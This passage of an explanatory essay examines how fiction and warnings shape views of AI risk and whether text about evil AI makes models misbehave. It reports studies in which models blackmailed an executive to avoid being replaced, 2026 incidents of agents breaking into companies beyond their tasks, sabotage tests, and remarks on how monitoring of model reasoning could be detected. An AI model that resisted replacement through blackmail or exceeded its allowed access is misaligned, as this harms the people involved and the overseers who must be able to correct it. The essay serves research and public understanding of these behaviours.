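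It did less to calm the press. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quoted Hawking's remark about malice under a headline saying that AI could wipe out humanity. The headline was fair, because Hawking had denied only that the machine would hate anyone. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* had better reason to complain in January 2015, when CNET and the BBC ran alarming headlines about an even-handed letter on AI safety from the institute.

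The slogan also leaves out a large part of the problem. The teacher and Hawking agreed that AI would not be evil, but the teacher feared unpredictable software that does harm without knowing it, while Hawking feared a superintelligence that could know about the people in its way and disregard them. Only Hawking's machine is dangerous because it is competent. Robodebt and the Cruise car did harm because they made mistakes, so an official who had learned the slogan might not count either as an AI risk.

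People who mean harm also get overlooked. Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes two main dangers. One is a machine programmed to do something devastating, such as an autonomous weapon in the wrong hands. The other is a machine that finds a destructive way to do something useful. The page concludes that these examples show a concern with competence, not malevolence, but a person who turns such a weapon on a crowd is malevolent. The conclusion also leaves out machines that become malicious through a training mistake like OpenAI's reversed sign.

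### Is the danger like *The Terminator* after all?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who goes by skluug argues that researchers should stop denying that their concerns about AI resemble *The Terminator*. The writer reduces the case for worrying about AI to two claims: people may build machines more powerful than themselves, and those machines may not share their goals. The film starts from the same claims. Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, although the journalist Kelsey Piper dismissed such films in 2021 as stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". A machine that removes people because they might interfere with its plans is close to what Yudkowsky has warned about.

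skluug also thinks the denial misleads people. Someone who says that the risk is nothing like the film, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, will leave listeners confused or suspicious. The journalist Dylan Matthews ran into this problem in an article for Vox which promised that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. He took a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano to be about machines that are good at persuasion. Christiano replied that by "influence" he had also meant control of the military, and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator".

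skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and fear of ridicule is a poor reason to deny a real similarity. But the comparison still conveys the motive badly. Piper had covered AI risk as a journalist and remembered a hatred that the film does not contain. People who hear that the danger is "like *The Terminator*" will learn how bad the outcome could be and may well get the reason wrong.

The essay also expresses hope that films could win political support. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped do this for work on asteroids, but a real comet had struck Jupiter a few years before those films, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

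The psychologist Steven Pinker makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the warnings resemble the films too closely. In 2015 he wrote that visions of AI catastrophe project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He regards intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and the wish to dominate as a separate trait that evolved in people and that engineers don't need to copy. If he is right, the AI that Yudkowsky and Hawking warn about still has the film villain's wish to dominate, even though they removed its hatred.

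A biologist put a similar objection to Hawking on Reddit, arguing that living things compete for resources because natural selection made them do so, and that machines have no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals at all. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would probably seek both. This is a good answer to Pinker's point about motives, because the robot that fetches coffee resists being switched off only so that it can fetch the coffee.

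Pinker has another argument, which Omohundro's point does not address. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The break-ins of 2026 make this argument less reassuring, because they happened during tests that some of the most capable developers had set up wrongly. Still, nothing in those incidents resembled an attempt to rule the world.

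### Do warnings of doom crowd out present harms?

Other critics think the warnings focus on distant dangers at the expense of present ones. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed science fiction for this focus. One said that superintelligence is not necessarily the greatest risk just because it is easy to tell vivid stories about it.

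Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that nobody has to choose between future risks and present problems, since work on safe machines can help with both. Their survey sorts the sceptics' arguments by the mistake each one supposedly contains, so it was unlikely to find a good argument among them. Experiments can help to show whether warnings of doom distract the public from present problems.

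For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with the opening of an article, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. If reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms, the first group should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

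| How participants rated present harms | Experiment | Change after reading about doom | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

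The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale. But only one of the six changes in the table is in the direction of distraction, and its corrected p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, three or four uncorrected p-values would be expected to fall below that threshold by chance.

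The third experiment, with 4,800 people, was the largest and did not repeat the fall of 0.42. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on perceived impact, which excludes a fall that large. Unlike the earlier experiment, it included only Americans and had each person rate every statement instead of one. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction will dismiss bias or lost jobs. Hoes was not trying to defend talk of extinction, which she called "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

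A study participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but parliaments and newspapers have limited time and space. A committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for welfare software. To test whether warnings about one risk reduce attention to the other, researchers would have to count hearings, laws and research grants before and after a wave of warnings.

Campaigners may have a different reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public responds more to nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Events have since made the two kinds of risk harder to separate. An AI agent that breaks into a company does harm now, and it also behaves in the sort of way that the long-range warnings describe.

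### Two presidents watch a film

Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames* may be a case of a film influencing government policy. He saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. According to journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), a few days later he described the plot to advisers and members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into computers like those in the film. Vessey returned a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

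Official records show that Reagan watched the film and signed the directive. The exchange with Vessey appears to rest largely on later recollections, and nobody can show that the directive depended on it. Reagan signed the directive fifteen months after watching the film, and it is about foreign spies. Specialists had been warning about the weakness since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the screenwriters, so the film may have brought Reagan an expert warning that had not reached him by other means.

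There is better evidence from Congress, where a 1984 House committee report on a computer crime bill cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. In both cases, officials were interested in the teenager who broke in, and the film's computer, which doesn't understand the harm it could cause, seems to have played no part.

Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The AP reported this on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

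Reed, the named witness for this story, spoke within months of the event. He did not claim that the film caused the order, and the timing suggests it did not. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in 2022 and obtained safety promises from seven companies in July 2023, the month the film came out. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices. The order covered fraud, discrimination and jobs as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. Its definition of those models mentions systems that could escape human control by deception, which recalls the Entity, but researchers had been describing that danger for years. The film probably added some urgency to a policy already under way.

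### Terminators at the Pentagon

Two American defence officials have used the Terminator films to explain their worries about machines, though neither described a machine that hates people. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) recalls that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Bob Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

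Reynolds worries that such language encourages an arms race, because nobody wants to be the side without Terminators. He also thinks it draws attention away from the ordinary software that sorts intelligence and helps officers choose targets, where a misidentified house is a more immediate danger than a robot revolt. General John Shanahan, by contrast, told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction".

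These quotations show how officials presented their concerns, which is weaker evidence than a record of how they reached a decision. A policy can also get its nickname from a film that did not inspire it. Critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy, nicknamed Reagan's missile defence programme "Star Wars" to mock it. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the programme's advisory panel in 1985 because he thought the software could not be trusted to work.

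### What AI researchers read

These stories might influence researchers more deeply, since many researchers grew up with them and now build the machines. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain for *What AI researchers read* and found that literature played a part in their research focus, career choices, research communities, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and ideas about future societies.

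*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction influencing researchers. Asimov's robot stories helped draw one researcher into robotics. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team want a cooler interface but did not give them their ideas. A major research centre named two common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she ought to read them. Some interviewees mentioned films such as *The Terminator* when talking to the public, often to explain that their own work was nothing like that.

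Dillon thinks that claims of direct influence are rarely as clear as they seem. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine in 1945, though people often credit his fiction with inventing it. One of his stories did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to work on a lift into space, but six months of effort produced nothing.

Twenty people in one country are too few to represent the field, and researchers may not know what has shaped their thinking. The interviews also do not show whether reading Asimov as a child leads engineers to expect machines to act without understanding, or whether people who already expect this enjoy his puzzles about badly worded orders.

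### Describing the incidents of 2026

After the break-ins of 2026, officials and journalists had real machines to describe. The UK's AI Security Institute used the dry phrase "unsanctioned actions", while Schneier, writing about AI agents in general, used the more dramatic "go rogue" in a title. "Rogue" suits the OpenAI agents that knowingly went beyond their tasks to attack Hugging Face. But the word doesn't explain why they did it, and a reader who thinks of Skynet is unlikely to guess that they were mainly trying to pass a test.

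Two headlines about Mythos 5 made the model sound more certain that it was causing harm than the evidence allowed, though neither called it evil. Kumari's headline said that the model "ignored risks", which suggests that it recognized them and set them aside, although it had often persuaded itself that they weren't real. The Indian Express's headline said that the model "kept targeting real people", but that finding came from simulated reruns.

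Calm language can mislead just as badly. In July, Anthropic spoke of an operational failure, which made its models sound merely misinformed, but it withdrew that reading in September. To be accurate in August, a newspaper would have had to report that nobody yet knew how much the models had understood.

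## Can stories about evil machines make real ones misbehave?

News reports about the break-ins of 2026 will probably end up in the training text of later language models, beside *The Terminator* and decades of warnings from researchers. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that such text may do harm, because a model that learns to predict essays about powerful AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself.

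The proposed mechanism starts in pre-training, when a model has to predict what all sorts of characters will do next. In stories, detectives usually search for clues, and computers often resist being switched off. Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, in the situations its developers thought to include. In a situation they left out, the model may act as AI characters usually do. It may have learned from stories that AI systems resist being switched off, and could apply that pattern without mistaking its surroundings for fiction.

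### Blackmail in an invented office

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of the email at invented firms. In the main scenario, the model plays an email agent called Alex, with instructions to serve American interests. It learns from emails that the firm is adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shares this outlook. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair.

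The researchers did not tell the models to blackmail Johnson, but they made the alternatives look hopeless. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind, that the chief executive could not be reached, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, though a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 per cent. These models had presumably read many of the same stories about AI, so the stories alone can't explain why GPT-4.1 was more than five times as likely to blackmail Johnson as GPT-4o.

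The models behaved well when the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, but either one could be enough to produce misconduct. Anthropic reports that the models recognised the ethical objections and went ahead anyway. They threatened Johnson to keep their position or reach their goal, so they resemble Colossus more than AM, which tortures people out of hatred.

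In another experiment, the researchers had Claude assess whether it was in a test before it acted. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, which is evidence against the idea that Claude was knowingly playing a villain in a story. A learned expectation about AI is still a possible explanation, because it could affect Claude whether or not Claude thought the situation was real.

### What good stories changed

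Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried to remove it. They considered whether training had rewarded such conduct by mistake, or whether it was a side effect of training in other skills. They now mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and so had not taught the model how to behave as an agent with tools such as an email account. They think Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that position to do.

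One clue comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved often when the prompt called the AI Claude, and considerably more when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the other AI characters the model could play. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't show where the model had learned about those other characters.

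The team then tried to improve models' behavior with fiction. A language model wrote stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The researchers trained a base model, one that has had only pre-training, on 14 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of these stories. Although the stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail, the model misbehaved significantly less than a copy that wasn't trained on them.

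A larger set of documents about the constitution and good stories brought the blackmail rate down from 65 to 19 per cent. In about 12,000 of the stories, an AI character coped with criticism, set limits or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on mental health matters, or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well.

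Researchers also trained Claude on chat transcripts instead of stories. Transcripts that only showed an AI refusing to misbehave had little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better.

| What the researchers added | What they measured | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the constitution and good stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |
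| Refusals | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Refusals with good reasons | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |

The first row uses a different measure, so readers can't use the table to rank stories against transcripts. But the advice in the last row included no AI in trouble, and 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons. Developers can evidently fix much of the problem without fiction.

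### Anthropic's claim about the cause

Anthropic claimed more than the experiments support when it announced these results. In a post on X, reprinted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". It added that its post-training at the time had not made the behaviour worse or better. Kutasov and colleagues write more cautiously that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they report no test of this.

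The caution was missing from headlines such as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web also wrote that the AI characters in the new training data were cornered in the same kinds of scenarios as Claude had been. That was true of the refusals but not of the stories, so the stories' success is more surprising than the article suggests.

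Stories about well-behaved machines might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, so a reduction doesn't prove that stories about evil machines were the cause. In the experiment with 14 million tokens, the comparison model was trained on no extra stories of any kind, so nobody knows whether stories about decent people would have helped as much.

To test the claim, researchers would have to train copies of a model that differ only in how much text about evil AI is in their pretraining data, give every copy the same post-training, and then run them all through the Johnson scenario.

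### Varying what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did much of this with small models. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For one version they removed documents that discussed AI or described hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the pre-training documents. For two others they kept the ordinary text and added documents written by language models, equal to about 1 per cent of the total. The added documents showed AI systems misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other.

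The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The researchers left the other 1,503 uncovered to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
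|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim, because the model made fewer bad choices when it was trained on less text about AI. But the filter removed scientific papers, news and text about friendly robots as well as evil ones, so the result can't show that fiction caused the bad choices.

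The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. For each scenario it was tested on, the model was trained on an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI took the bad option, but its rate of choosing that option rose by only six points. On the other scenarios, the rate did not rise. A model that picked answers at random would score 50 per cent, so a rate of 51 per cent could come from guessing as easily as from a tendency to choose the bad option.

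All four versions then went through the same post-training. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version that had read about well-behaved AI still did best, making bad choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary version. Surprisingly, the version with the extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to target. When they saved the bad examples for the end of pre-training, the effect on the base model was larger, and some of the increases in bad choices survived post-training. An earlier online summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that harmless further fine-tuning moved models back towards the rates they had before post-training, as one would expect if models fall back on earlier behaviour.

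Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. In their experiments, these books helped much less than short documents about what an AI had done in a high-stakes situation and why. The researchers point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories may have worked because they kept closer to the AI's own decisions and reasons, and because its models were far more capable. If so, a novel about an evil machine may also teach a model less than a two-page summary of the book would.

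### A larger model and a failed replication

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It compared three copies of the model, one trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics and programming, with no safety training that might have hidden a difference between them.

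The copies scored in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but their scores were closer together. In most tests of conversation, the copy trained on text about good AI did no better than the one trained on text about bad AI. When the copies worked as agents, the average scores of all three were not significantly different.

OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail scenario, which comes closest of all these experiments to testing Anthropic's claim about blackmail itself. The copy with the good documents behaved better than the copy with the bad ones. But the copy with the bad documents, which were about misbehaving AI, did not blackmail more than the copy with neither, and apparently did so less.

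The result doesn't refute the claim, because all three copies had already trained on ordinary internet text. After thousands of stories about rebellious machines, a model may learn little from more of them. OpenAI also warns that such documents may teach a model to recognise a test instead of improving its conduct. Filtering a large model's original training text would be more informative, but the developer would have to repeat all of its pre-training.

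The effect may disappear in large models because later training so easily overrides what a model learned from earlier text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes models that chose which ship to send on a trading voyage. One was first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and the rate fell to 13 per cent.

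By the same reasoning, a little relevant safety training ought to override the influence of a great many bad stories. But in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values each should have, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. The documents a model was trained on earlier seem to matter most where its later training doesn't settle how it should behave, as was the case when Claude 4 acted as an agent.

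### Villains without circuits

Human characters can influence a model too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice and no AI appears. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful at first but, after an insult, starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

Afterwards the researchers had a language model play a user who needed help with subjects such as medicine, money or a tripping circuit breaker. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A copy trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 per cent of the time, which indicates that GPT-4.1 had learned the behaviour from fiction.

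In other experiments, the stories had helpful and dismissive characters, and each type had its own odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees. The model tended to pick up the habit of the helpful type, which resembles the assistant it is trained to be. Characters from famous universities also influenced the model more than otherwise identical characters from less famous ones did.

If pre-training works the same way, a story's influence depends on how much the villain resembles a chatbot. HAL, who is courteous and useful until he starts killing, might then influence a model more than the Terminator does, and a treacherous human secretary might influence it as much as either. This is still a guess, because fine-tuning on a few thousand similar stories influences a model much more than including them among billions of other documents in pre-training. In the main experiments, the model was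 also trained to write the stories itself in reply to a user's request.

### Other explanations for the blackmail

The AI Futures Project, the strongest critic of the hypothesis, has a personal stake in it. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI systems that escape human control, and some readers told it that such writing might bring about what it describes. Tice and colleagues based their question about the AI's successor on a passage from the scenario. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pre-training does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained, and hardly ever like a film robot. The group expects post-training's influence to grow further relative to pre-training's as companies devote more of their computing power to training by trial and error, which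 may reward a ruthless focus on success.

The main evidence that stories about machines can make real ones misbehave is a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained copies of Claude on invented articles claiming either that Claude often cheats on its tasks or that it never does. The copy trained on articles saying it often cheats did cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's conduct removed most of the difference.

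This is a good argument about situations that post-training covers, but one reader of the essay objected that the hypothesis concerns situations post-training doesn't cover, such as the invented office. The gap in Claude's safety training and the text about AI are therefore compatible explanations, since the gap explains why nothing stopped Claude and the text might explain why it chose blackmail over other responses.

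But the choice of blackmail also has a simpler explanation. The prompt gave the model a goal and the information that replacement would defeat it, and left one effective way to prevent this, so a capable model could have worked out the plan for itself. It could also have learned about blackmail from crime novels and court reports. To test whether stories about AI play a part, researchers could keep the same office but have the model play a human employee whom Johnson is about to dismiss. If it blackmailed him just as often, stories about AI would explain little of the behavior.

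No one has separated the effects of fiction from those of warnings about AI. Turner's concern included essays by people who worry about AI, and the documents that Tice and colleagues added included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. Reports of models misbehaving in tests also add to the text about AI behaving badly. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training had ended before the blackmail results came out, so that the scenario could not be in their pre-training data.

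The experiments also don't show whether stories could make a machine malicious, since blackmail and creating a secretly loyal successor both serve some further purpose. Tice and colleagues looked for malice more directly with a personality test, which included questions such as whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business in revenge. A model trained on text about misbehaving AI, with most other text about AI removed, scored lowest of all for traits such as psychopathy. Multiple-choice answers from a small model are weak evidence, but they give no sign that such training makes a model spiteful.

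### Should writers stop, or should developers filter?

A single author can do very little about this. A novel of 100,000 words comes to perhaps 130,000 tokens, or about one part in four million of the text in Tice and colleagues' main pre-training stage. The documents they added at that stage were equivalent to about 38,000 such novels, and even that many accounts of bad AI had a small effect. Turner doesn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a noticeable difference. It would also deprive the public of warnings that may be correct, and the older stories would still be available as training data.

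Developers can do more, because they choose the training text. Filtering barely lowered the average score of Tice and colleagues' model on general tests of ability, from 0.49 to 0.48. But in an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a member of the team wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because models would then reason much less well about AI and might be worse at helping with safety research. Narrower filters make more sense. Tice and colleagues suggest that a developer might remove detailed descriptions of how companies monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model work out when it is being watched.

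Adding good examples reduces a model's ability slightly more, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average in the same tests, but it can be done in the last 1 per cent of a base model's training. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a 5,000-dollar grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" for this purpose. A developer may not need to write about good AI as fast as the internet produces stories about evil AI, which The Next Web doubts Anthropic can do. Developers decide how much of each goes into a model's training, and Tice and colleagues had language models produce nearly 15 million documents.

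A developer who relies on good examples could still be misled about whether they worked. After the 164 profit-seeking examples, Baines and colleagues' model usually ignored the charter when it chose a ship, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter.
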